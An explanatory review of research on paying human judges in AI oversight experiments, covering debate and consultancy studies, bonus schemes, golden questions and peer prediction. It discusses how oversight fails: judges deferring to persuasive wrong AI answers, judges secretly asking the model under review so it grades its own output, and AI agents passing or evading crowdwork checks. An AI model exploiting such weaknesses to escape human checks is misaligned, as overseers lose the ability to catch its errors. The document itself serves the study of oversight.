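In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock had people read the evidence in a criminal case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, and so did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. People who knew beforehand avoided this mistake. An experimenter who wants rationales to improve verdicts should therefore tell judges about the requirement before they read the AI's argument. A judge who learns of it only after choosing an answer is more likely to write a defence of that answer. Judges also shouldn't know which answer the experimenter favours, or whether the experimenter expects the AI to be trustworthy.

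A crowdsourcing experiment in *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) fits this pattern. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were tricky. For example, a president counts as having lived in the country she leads, but somebody who works in a city may not live there. The 51 workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time. Another 116 workers also had to explain each answer, and 66% of their first answers were right.

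Workers answered each question before they wrote their reasons, so writing the reasons can't have improved the answer to that question. They may have thought harder because they knew they would have to give reasons, or learned something by explaining earlier answers. Drapeau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the two versions retained different kinds of workers.

Paying for the quality of a rationale makes a judge accountable for her reasoning, while a bonus for each correct judgment makes her accountable for the result, and the difference may matter. Early laboratory studies, such as Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), mostly favoured accountability for reasoning. But *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reported the opposite from a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters accountable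 for their results became more accurate than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time.

The second group was better at sharing knowledge, however, and people who read what its members wrote made better forecasts. This gives some support for paying judges for reasons that help others, even if writing them improves the judges' own accuracy less. But the forecasters could learn from how events turned out, whereas an overseer judging an AI's answer may never find out whether she was right.

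### Do other people's reasons correct mistakes or spread them?

In MicroTalk, the workers who had to explain their answers went on to read an argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 66% to 71%. The arguments came from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, which gave them an advantage. In an early prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a right answer as good arguments persuaded to correct a wrong one. Showing workers arguments for both sides before they answered hadn't helped either, and it didn't help in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn debates.

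The researchers then tried arguments they had written themselves. These convinced workers to switch answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers. But workers who switched were no more likely to switch to the right answer. Accuracy after reconsidering was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It is therefore unclear whether the better-written arguments helped workers tell good arguments from bad.

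Workers earned 5 cents for each step, an extra 5 cents for each high-quality argument, and an extra 5 cents for a right answer after reconsidering. Everyone who did these steps could earn the same bonuses, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the money. Drapeau and colleagues listed paying for convincing arguments as an idea for future work.

They did find a way to pick workers who gained more from reconsidering. Workers whose explanations usually scored above the median on a formula for reading difficulty reached 78% accuracy after reading opposing arguments. But the formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so a bonus based on it would encourage people to use longer ones. The filter may also be unreliable. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, tried it in pilots on a similar task, and it did little except shrink the pool of workers.

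The MicroTalk results have a further problem. All 20 of its test sentences did show that the person had lived in the place, so the right answer was always "true". A worker who simply became more willing to say "true" would have improved as much as one who had learned to recognise a good argument.

Chen and colleagues replaced the written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On the task about where people had lived, this raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading one opposing argument. They used the MicroTalk sentences and three more, so most right answers were again "true". They also tested 12 workers on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, which avoids this problem, and the workers improved from 66.7% to 98.8%.

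Chatting was expensive. Each discussion took a worker an average of 225 seconds, including time waiting for replies, and paid 50 cents. Reading an argument and reconsidering took an average of 14 seconds and paid 5 cents. By a rough calculation, each question cost 50 cents per worker with chat and about 4 cents without it, and each point of accuracy cost around five times as much with chat.

Workers on the word puzzles earned 50 cents for joining a discussion and another 25 cents if they had the right answer at the end. Neither partner earned anything for winning the argument, so a worker who realised she was wrong gained by changing her answer. An AI consultant told to defend the gold watch won't concede, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to answer the judge's doubts. The puzzle result therefore shows how well people can correct each other when both want the right answer.

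### Scoring reasons with a language model

Grading every rationale by hand is slow, and two recent schemes use AI models for some of the work. One, from *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024), compares a student's review of a classmate's homework with the instructor's review of the same homework.

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of many students' answers to one problem and lists the points they raise, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct.
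2. For each review, the model records whether the instructor approved or disapproved of each point. This shows how common each mistake is.
3. The model does the same for the student's review, where it can also record that the student didn't mention a point.
4. A formula scores the student's opinions against the instructor's.

The formula gives more credit for noticing something unusual. Suppose one proof in five gets the first step wrong.

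| What the student writes | Score if the step is wrong | Score if the step is right |
|---|---|---|
| The step is wrong | 1 | 0.375 |
| The step is right | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing, or "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the proof expects 0.5 whatever she writes. For example, if she says the step is wrong, she expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two scores for mistaken opinions, which would let her earn 0.575 by approving the step blindly.)

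Wu and Hartline prove that honest reviewers earn the most if the language model reads every text perfectly. If it makes mistakes, honesty may not earn the most, but a reviewer who hasn't looked at the homework still can't expect to earn more than by writing "I don't know", even with text designed to fool the model. Simply asking a language model to grade a review doesn't provide this protection, and the researchers could raise those grades by manipulating the text.

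In a test on 628 existing reviews by 59 students, the scheme's scores ranked the students much as the instructor did, and matched their overall course grades better than the instructor's own scores for the reviews did. The students hadn't written their reviews to earn a high score from the model, so the test doesn't show how people would behave if the model's scores decided their pay.

An experimenter using this scheme with judges of AI would need an expert's explanation for each question as well as the answer. For Si's story, the explanation might point out that the three quotations leave out the banquet. A judge would score well for noticing this but not for repeating the adviser's case. But the proofs assume that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing, and neither is true of a judge who has fallen for a persuasive wrong answer. The guarantee against cheating doesn't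 cover her either, because she has read the material.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to score written reviews without an expert explanation. It uses peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Two people review the same research paper, and a language model rewrites both reviews in a standard form so that a shared writing style doesn't affect the score. The model then estimates the probability of the second review given the first. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of that probability.

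In a second version, the model also sees the paper's abstract, so a review that only restates the abstract adds nothing. Suppose the model gives a 5% chance, from the abstract alone, that the second reviewer will complain about a missing comparison. If the first review mentions the same flaw and raises the chance to 40%, that review adds log₂(0.40 / 0.05) = 3 bits.

Lu and colleagues prove that reviewing carefully and honestly is close to the best strategy if the other reviewer does the same, the model's predictions are accurate enough, and the payments cover the effort. To test the scores, they replaced human reviews from a 2020 conference with reviews by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In the version that used the abstract, scores fell by 5.4 points on average, but the change varied widely between reviews (standard deviation 14.7).

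If the changes follow a bell curve, as the researchers found they roughly did, the human review would score higher only about 64% of the time. An experimenter would need to average around 20 reviews to reach 95%, so the score is too noisy to set a fair bonus for a single rationale. Newer models write much better reviews than GPT-4 did, so the gap may be smaller now. Nobody earned money from these scores either, and the researchers didn't study how people might manipulate them.

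Two judges who believe the same false argument may well give the same reasons, in which case each judge's reasons would predict the other's very well. An experimenter could try to prevent this by giving the model the AI's argument in place of the abstract, so that judges earned nothing for repeating the argument. But a judge who spotted the missing banquet would earn more only if her observation helped the model predict the other judge's reasons, and it probably wouldn't if the other judge hadn't noticed the banquet was missing.

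### Paid reasons and persuasive wrong answers

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some judges to be paid for their reasons and then compared how often they and the other judges accepted persuasive wrong answers. Workers in the MicroTalk prototype saw arguments for wrong answers, and many accepted them. But those arguments came from other workers who presumably believed them, and the study didn't compare different payments for reasons.

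A direct test would need at least three groups of judges who see the same consultancies, in half of which the adviser argues for the wrong answer. One group would give only verdicts, one would also give reasons without extra pay, and one would earn a bonus for the quality of its reasons. Comparing the first two groups would show whether giving reasons helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the bonus adds anything. The experimenter would also have to check that writing reasons hadn't just made judges more suspicious of every adviser.

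Repeating the test with judges who can search the story could show whether reasons help only those judges, as the web-page results suggest they might. If so, an experimenter with a fixed budget should pay for access to the evidence before paying for explanations. Experimenters could also count how many of the quotations in the judges' rationales came from the adviser's argument. A judge who uses only those quotations may be giving her honest reasons, but she hasn't checked anything herself.

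## How do judges earn the bonus without doing the judging?

A per-correct bonus pays for any verdict that matches the answer key, however the judge reached it. The judge can guess, look the answer up, ask a chatbot, or accept the claims of the AI under review without checking them. Any of these can pay better than careful judging, and a safeguard against one often doesn't prevent the others.

### Guessing fast

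Parrish and colleagues' single-turn debates paid judges 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents for each right answer. At those rates, a careful judge who spends 90 seconds a question and gets 65% right earns $16.40 an hour. A judge who answers by coin flip every 20 seconds earns $63 an hour, as long as the questions don't run out.

A bigger bonus widens the gap. A penalty for wrong answers works much better on paper.

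| Pay per question | Careful judge, per hour | Coin-flipper, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cents, plus 40 cents if right | $16.40 | $63.00 |
| 15 cents, plus $1 if right | $32.00 | $117.00 |
| 15 cents, plus 40 cents if right, minus 70 cents if wrong | $6.60 | $0 |
| Plus $1.37 if right, minus $1.37 if wrong | $16.44 | $0 |

The 70-cent penalty wipes out the guesser's earnings but also more than half of the careful judge's. The scheme in the last row restores the careful judge's average pay but exposes her to a lot of risk. Over 20 questions, she has about a 5% chance of getting fewer than ten right and owing the experimenter money. If the experimenter forgives such debts, guessing becomes profitable again. A judge who flips a coin then keeps any winnings without having to cover any losses, so she averages $2.41 for less than seven minutes' work, or nearly $22 an hour.

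Limiting each judge to 20 questions also helps, but less than it seems to. The careful judge now earns more in total, $8.20 in half an hour compared with the guesser's $7.00 in under seven minutes. But she earns only $1.20 for the extra 23 minutes, or about $3 an hour, and she could have spent that time on somebody else's task. With the limit in place, though, a larger bonus does reward care. Raising it to $1.30 pays the careful judge about $10 an hour for the extra time.

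Parrish and colleagues relied mostly on their catch trials, but they could exclude a worker only after she had seen five, which takes about 50 questions. Someone guessing at random would have earned about $17.50 in those 17 minutes, if the catch trials paid like the other questions, and would still have an even chance of passing. The experimenter could put the catch trials near the start, or require four correct answers out of five instead of three. The stricter rule would pass only 19% of guessers, but it would also exclude about one in ten honest workers whose accuracy on catch trials matched the study's median of 89%.

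An entry test probably did more. Before the main task, 400 people took a paid reading test with four options per question, and 249 passed. Someone guessing at random had almost no chance of getting in, and those who passed had something to lose.

### Looking the answer up

A judge who can find the answer online will pass every catch trial. With a 40-cent bonus and two options, finding the answer earns 20 cents more on average than guessing.

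The best evidence that bonuses encourage this comes from a representative online survey in Germany. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, asked 3,696 people how much the country's public schools spend per child each year (€7,400). A randomly chosen group could earn tokens worth about 33 cents if their answer was roughly right. The bonus raised the share of roughly right answers from 37% to 50% and doubled the time people spent on the question.

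The bonus seems to have improved accuracy by getting people to search online rather than think harder. Answers bunched at €6,000, €6,300, €6,500 and €6,700, which were among the top results on Google. The share of people who gave one of the figures from those results rose from 2% without a bonus to about 14% with one. In a further experiment with over 4,000 people, the researchers paid nothing for accuracy but encouraged some participants to search online, and their accuracy rose by about as much as it had with the bonus.

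The same bonus did not improve accuracy on a question about average earnings by level of education, a figure that is hard to find online, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on it. The same pattern appears in tasks where effort doesn't help, such as the accented speech in Ho and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that much of the bonus's effect on the other question came from people looking up the answer.

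People also look up answers when they aren't paid to be right. Clifford and Jerit (2016), in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, ran ten studies and asked participants afterwards whether they had got help. Between 24% and 41% of students admitted it, compared with 4% to 7% of workers on Mechanical Turk. Clifford and Jerit's explanation is that Mechanical Turk workers lose money when they stop to search, because they could be doing another task. If so, flat pay per task discourages searching, and a bonus for each correct answer weakens that deterrent.

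They tried three remedies on a group of 845 students.

| Instructions | Admitted looking answers up | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41% | 5.1 |
| A request not to, in forgiving language | 22% | 4.5 |
| A request, plus a 30-second limit per question | 16% | 4.3 |
| A request, plus a yes-or-no promise not to | 9.5% | 4.4 |

Clifford and Jerit recommend the promise, which only five of 222 students refused to make. Its advantage over a plain request may be smaller than it looks in the first column, because people who have just broken a promise are less likely to admit it, and the two groups' scores were almost the same. A time limit short enough to stop searching will also hurry honest people, since the median student who admitted looking answers up took 27 seconds a question. Prior and colleagues gave their partisans about a minute, which by 2014 would have been plenty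 of time to look up an answer.

Another approach is to catch people afterwards. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) describe "catch" questions so obscure that a right answer suggests the person looked it up. An experimenter could mix a few of these in with the real questions and drop anyone who does suspiciously well on them.

Whether this matters depends on the experiment's purpose. A real overseer should look things up, and the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind were allowed to. But a debate experiment that hides the story from the judge is meant to measure how well she can tell a good argument from a bad one, and it can't do that if she finds the story. The story about Si Pond is free to read on Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, and she could find it by pasting a quotation from the gold-watch argument into a search engine.

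### Asking another AI

Parrish and colleagues hired their judges before ChatGPT existed. A judge today can paste the question, the arguments and even the story into a chatbot and copy its verdict. If she would be 60% accurate alone and the chatbot is 90% accurate, copying saves her the reading and, with a 40-cent bonus per correct answer, raises her expected bonus by 12 cents a question.

Estimates of how many crowdworkers use language models to do their tasks vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one to summarise a medical abstract in mid-2023. A few weeks later, the estimate for a similar task on Prolific was about a third. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of survey answers written with AI assistance ranged from under 10% on Prolific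 to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

All of these figures depend on software or researchers recognising AI-written text. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses better evidence, the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, matched to 712,930 pieces of work. Only 1% of the work involved ChatGPT, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate of AI use among these workers may be higher, since three-quarters of them also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see.

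A rate of 1% is reassuring for online research in general but less so for judging experiments. Workers have little reason to consult a chatbot in most Prolific studies, but they have a good reason when they must summarise a medical abstract or are paid for answering a hard question correctly. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers used ChatGPT more often in studies that paid more, even after controlling for study duration.

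Judges also risk little by using AI. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted work, almost the same rate as for other work. They paid for all 60 pieces of work where the chats showed that the instructions had banned AI. Prolific's AI detector checks only free text, but more than half of the assisted work included a choice, a rating or an exact answer. A judge's verdict is usually one click, which looks the same whether the judge or an AI made the decision.

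Experimenters can make using AI less convenient. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to different instructions and obstacles. Asking workers directly not to use AI and blocking copy and paste cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.8%. However, workers who had been asked not to use AI left more of the essential information out of their own summaries, and blocking copy and paste removes one of the best clues to AI use. Among 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, only 11 admitted it, so asking people afterwards will miss most cases. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which is a good reason to make judges type a rationale even if nobody grades it.

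Some workers might have an AI agent complete the whole study for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent and concluded that a coherent answer is no longer evidence of a human respondent. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that the danger is overstated. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Measurements so far support their view, at least on Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with only 17% of AI agents.

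That gap will probably shrink as agents improve. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey early in the year. Three of them ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity. No single check caught all nine. Written answers distinguished them from people most clearly, which also supports asking judges for reasons.

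When a judge in an oversight experiment secretly asks a chatbot, the results will make people look better at supervising AI than they are. If the chatbot is the model under review, the model is evaluating its own output.

### Copying the AI under review

If the AI is usually right, a judge can earn most of the bonuses by accepting every answer, without consulting a second AI. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and she would be right 60% of the time on her own. With a 40-cent bonus for each correct judgment, she earns an average of 34 cents a question by accepting every answer and 24 cents by using her own judgment. Accepting every answer takes almost no time and breaks no rules, but it catches none of the AI's errors.

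A judge who reads the argument and overrules the AI whenever she disagrees can earn less than one who always accepts its answer. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, and her own reading is right 60% of the time whether or not the AI is right. Out of 100 answers, she will disagree with 9 of the 15 wrong ones and 34 of the 85 right ones. The AI is right in 79% of the cases where she disagrees, so she loses money on average by overruling it. Under a plain per-correct bonus, she earns more by acting on her disagreement only if she is more accurate than the AI, in this case above 85%. Judges hired to supervise AI systems that know more than they do will not meet this condition.

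In an influential early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that participants had cross-examined the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination helped. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than those who ended up with a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6), and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

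That could be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, which makes her 65% accurate alone, and the model is right 75% of the time on every question. If she defers whenever she doesn't know, she gets 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 82.5% right without assessing any arguments. But her advantage over the model alone nearly disappears as the questions get harder and the model gets better. If she knows 2% of the answers and the model is right 95% of the time, then in every thousand answers she corrects one wrong answer and accepts the other 49.

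The transcripts don't prove that this happened. People probably send more messages about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be correlated with wrong answers even if the conversations helped. On the QuALITY questions, where nobody could know the answer in advance, the number of messages made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions chosen so that prior knowledge would be little use, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). The AI was right on 75% of them. In the first experiment, 192 Prolific workers chatted with a 2023 OpenAI model and got 71% right, significantly fewer than if they had copied its answers. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that telling a random half of the workers about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how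 far people moved towards the AI's answer.

This is one of the few randomised tests of pay in an oversight experiment, but the bonus was odd. Workers would earn it if another AI, imitating how they questioned the model, became at least ten percentage points more accurate on 72 other questions. Nobody earned it, though one person came within a fraction of a point. A worker could hardly have known what to do differently to earn it, so we can learn little from the result about paying £6 for right answers.

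In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They recorded their screens and weren't allowed to use other AI tools. Half of them also got a list of research questions written by GPT-4. The first 67 people earned $17.50 a question whatever they answered. The other 39 were offered an extra $15 for each right answer, one of the largest bonuses in this literature.

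| What the judge had | Flat pay | With $15 per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% right | 74% right |
| GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 72% right | 75% right |

Copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 75% and earned an average of $11.25 a question in bonuses, so the $15 gave people a reason to research only if they expected to do better than GPT-4. Comparing the two waves doesn't isolate the effect of the money, because the researchers also changed the instructions. They let the second group stop when they were satisfied or carry on for longer, and required a written explanation.

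Under both pay schemes, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. This is more worrying than laziness, because they found facts that fitted part of the AI's answer and took them as support for the whole. Others deliberately deferred to the AI. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Ten more people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were far more spread out. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got only 50% and 58%. With just ten people, this could be luck. But it is what we would expect if seeing the AI's answer pulls both good and bad judges towards the AI's own score. If so, an experimenter can't use a per-correct bonus to identify the good judges.

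### Making errors worth catching

Most debate and consultancy experiments avoid this problem by making half the answers wrong. A judge who copies the AI's answer then earns only half the bonuses, and one whose own reading is right 60% of the time earns more by relying on it. This is a sensible way to measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show what they would do with an AI that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues kept their AI's accuracy at 75% for that reason.

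Judges who get used to an unreliable AI may also reject too many answers from a better one. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, where half of Claude's advice was wrong, people rejected 54% of the wrong advice and 11% of the right advice. If they treated an AI that was right 85% of the time the same way, then out of 100 answers they would catch eight of the 15 errors and reject about ten of the 85 right answers. They would be right 83% of the time, slightly less than if they had accepted everything, so they would lose money even though the overseer might be very happy with the result.

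The remedy, again, is to pay more for catching an error than for accepting a right answer. Suppose accepting a right answer pays 10 cents and rejecting a wrong one pays k times as much. A judge who thinks the answer has probability p of being right should reject it when

k × (1 − p) > p

Suppose the judge whose reading is right 60% of the time is judging an AI that is right 85% of the time. When she disagrees with the AI, the probability p that its answer is right is 79%, so she should reject the answer if k is above 3.8. When she agrees with the AI, p is 89.5%, and she should still reject the answer if k is above 8.5.

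| Pay for catching an error | Her most profitable strategy | Errors caught, out of 15 | Right answers rejected, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3.8 times as much | Accept everything | 0 | 0 |
| Between 3.8 and 8.5 times | Follow her own reading | 9 | 34 |
| More than 8.5 times | Reject everything | 15 | 85 |

The bonus rewards her for judging only when k is in the middle range, and the experimenter needs a fair idea of how accurate both the judge and the AI are to find that range. It is wider for better judges. A judge whose reading is right 80% of the time should follow it whenever k is between about 1.4 and 23. She would then catch 12 errors and reject 17 right answers.

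The incentive to read is also small. It is greatest when k is about 5.7, where a judge earns $8.50 per hundred answers by accepting everything or rejecting everything, and $10.20 by following her own reading. Reading therefore earns her less than two cents extra per answer. The experimenter would have to multiply both payments by at least ten to make several minutes of reading worthwhile.

The weaker judge also raises many false alarms, rejecting nearly four right answers for every error she catches. If an expert reviews all 43 answers she rejects, he will find nine errors, compared with six or seven if he checked 43 answers at random. That small improvement may be worth paying for if a missed error could do serious harm, but probably not if the answers are ordinary training data and the right answers she rejects are thrown away.

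All of this depends on her disagreeing with wrong answers more often than with right ones. A persuasive wrong answer can make that untrue. If the case for the gold watch convinces her as often as a case for the right answer would, reading it doesn't help her judge whether the answer is right. Paying her more for catching errors will then make her reject more answers, but she will reject right and wrong ones at the same rate.

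## How can judges be paid when nobody knows the right answer?

Bonuses for correct answers and scoring rules both need an answer key. A company that wants people to check an AI's chemistry or code may have nobody who knows the answer, especially if the AI is better at the subject than its staff. The company then can't pay judges a bonus for each correct answer, even though good judges matter most in these cases.

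A payer who doesn't know the right answer can still check judges' verdicts by hiding a few questions with known answers among the rest, asking the same judge the same question twice, comparing judges with each other, or waiting until the right answer is known.

### Hiding known questions among the others

Researchers call these known questions golden questions, and Parrish and colleagues' catch trials were one example. Suppose each question has a chance m of being golden, and a right answer to a golden question pays b. Careful reading raises the judge's chance of being right from g to a, and costs her c in time and tedium. If she can't tell which questions are golden, careful reading is worthwhile when

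m × b × (a − g) > c

A larger bonus can therefore make up for fewer checks. If reading raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to 80% and costs her 10 cents, a bonus on every question must be above 33 cents to make reading worthwhile. If only one question in ten is golden, the bonus must be above $3.33. The average cost per question is about 27 cents in both cases, but her pay depends much more on luck when fewer questions are golden. With two golden questions among twenty, a careful judge has a 4% chance of earning no bonus.

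Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, point out that one check would be enough for a worker who didn't mind risk, but they recommend more because most people do. They also compared two kinds of golden question on 90 Prolific workers. Each worker chose the safer response in nine pairs of AI responses. Two pairs were golden, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay.

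For 45 workers, the two golden pairs looked like all the others. For the other 45, the researchers added a line to each golden pair that told workers which response to select. In one pair, that response explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media, so workers had to give the wrong answer to the actual question to pass the check.

| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, workers who got both right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, workers who missed at least one |
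|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good workers from bad ones by 11 points instead of 7. With so few workers and only seven pairs each, the 4-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work, because all 90 workers could earn the same bonus.

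Theory gives a stronger reason to make the checks look ordinary. A judge who can recognise golden questions knows that no other question will be checked, so she has a reason to read only the golden ones. She could find the instructed kind by searching the page for "attention check". The researchers suggest a pool of a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because workers can learn to recognise the questions in a small pool.

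Golden questions also need answers that nobody disputes, or careful judges will fail them. The researchers chose theirs with a reward model, software trained to predict which responses people prefer, and used the pairs for which its predictions were most confident. But a persuasive wrong answer that fools most people would probably also get a high score from a model trained on people's ratings, and the wrong answer would then be marked as correct. Questions everyone agrees on also don't test whether a judge can resist a good argument for a false answer.

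A better golden question would have an independently settled answer and an AI arguing for the wrong option. The question about Si Pond fits, but a judge who has spent all day on chemistry would recognize a question about a space pilot as a test.

### Asking the same question twice

Some questions have no right answer even in principle. For example, AI companies often ask people which of two responses they prefer, and careful people can disagree. In a companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many of a worker's choices an expert would have to inspect to tell whether the worker was careful or careless. On three of four collections of preference data, the number was between 100 and 500. If a worker makes 1,000 choices a week, inspecting that many would take so much expert time that the company might as well hire experts to make the choices, and it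 would then need a way to check the experts' work.

The researchers suggest repeating some questions and counting how often the worker gives the same answer. Suppose she reads a share η of the questions carefully and guesses on the rest. When she reads carefully, she still changes her mind with probability δ/2. Her chance of agreeing with herself is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a worker who always reads carefully agrees with herself 95% of the time, one who reads 80% of the questions agrees 86% of the time, and one who always guesses agrees 50% of the time. By a rough calculation, about a hundred repeated questions would be enough to tell the first worker from the second, with a 5% chance of error either way.

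An expert check can be far less informative. Suppose the responses divide opinion, so that the worker and the expert each prefer the more popular one 70% of the time. A fully careful worker then agrees with the expert on 58% of questions, and a worker who reads only 80% of the questions agrees on 56.4%. Telling these two workers apart as reliably by counting agreements would take about 10,000 questions.

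The method's weakness is that it treats careless workers as if they chose at random. A worker who always picks the longer response agrees with herself 100% of the time, compared with 95% for the careful worker. Consistency also can't show whether a verdict is true. A judge who found the argument for the gold watch convincing on Monday will probably find it convincing on Thursday, and a bonus for consistency would reward her for both verdicts.

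The two papers also examine how to base pay on such checks. They measure the company's loss compared with being able to observe effort directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when workers earn a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, and 1/n when each successful check adds to their pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with the pass mark and 75% with pay per check. The loss shrinks more slowly with the pass mark because a worker who is almost certain to pass can relax a little and still collect the bonus. However, the pass mark gives the company clearer control over how careful the worker will be.

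### Paying judges for agreeing with each other

The simplest method is to pay judges for agreeing with the majority. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) did this in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, an experiment on political debates and essays. Participants judged each other's work and could earn money for spotting who was defending a view they didn't hold. The researchers knew who was doing so, but they had no answer key for which argument was better, so on that question they paid judges who agreed with the majority. They chose this method because it was easy to run and explain, although Schoenebeck had worked on more sophisticated ones.

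Tying judges' pay to their agreement with each other can help when most people who try will get the answer right. In Shaw, Horton and Chen's crowdwork experiment, a penalty for disagreeing with other workers was one of two schemes that clearly improved performance.

But majority matching gives a judge a reason to hide an unusual opinion. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) illustrates this with product reviews, and the same numbers work for computer programs. Suppose half of an AI's programs are sound. A sound program looks fine to 85% of judges, and a faulty one looks fine to 45%. A judge who thinks a program looks bad should conclude it is probably faulty, but there is still a 54% chance that the next judge will think it looks fine. If she earns money for matching that judge, she has a better chance of being paid if she says "fine".

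Their solution, peer prediction, uses her report to forecast the other judge's report and pays her for the accuracy of the forecast.

1. The judge says whether the program looks fine or bad.
2. The experimenter calculates how likely another judge is to say "fine" given her report. The figure is 54% if she said "bad" and 71% if she said "fine".
3. When the other judge's report comes in, the experimenter scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic rule.

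If she thinks the program looks bad and says so, the forecast is 54%, which matches her own belief, and her expected score is −1.00 bits. If she says "fine" instead, the forecast is higher than she believes it should be, and her expected score falls to −1.10 bits. She therefore expects a higher score from reporting honestly, as long as the other judge is honest too.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives two reasons why people rarely use peer prediction in practice. The experimenter has to know the percentages in advance, and judges may earn as much or more if they all do something other than tell the truth, such as saying "fine" every time.

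Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way round both problems, under certain assumptions. They pay two judges for agreeing on a question, minus the agreement that chance would produce:

pay = (1 if they match, 0 if not) − [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the shares of other questions on which each judge accepted the AI's answer. If both judges always accept, they always match, but the second part is also 1, so they earn nothing. Judges who toss a coin also earn nothing on average. If half of the AI's answers are right and both judges are right 80% of the time, they match on 68% of questions. They would match on 50% by chance, so they earn an average of 18 cents for every dollar at stake.

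### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking people two questions: what is your answer, and what share of other people will give each answer? An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log₂(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. People also lose points for inaccurate predictions. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half the group chooses. If people predicted 25%, the answer is surprisingly common and earns 1 bit by this formula. If they predicted 75%, it loses about 0.6 bits.

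This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A judge with a minority view gives a higher estimate of how many people share it than the majority does, so she can expect it to be more common than the group predicts. She therefore has a reason to report it, even though most people disagree.

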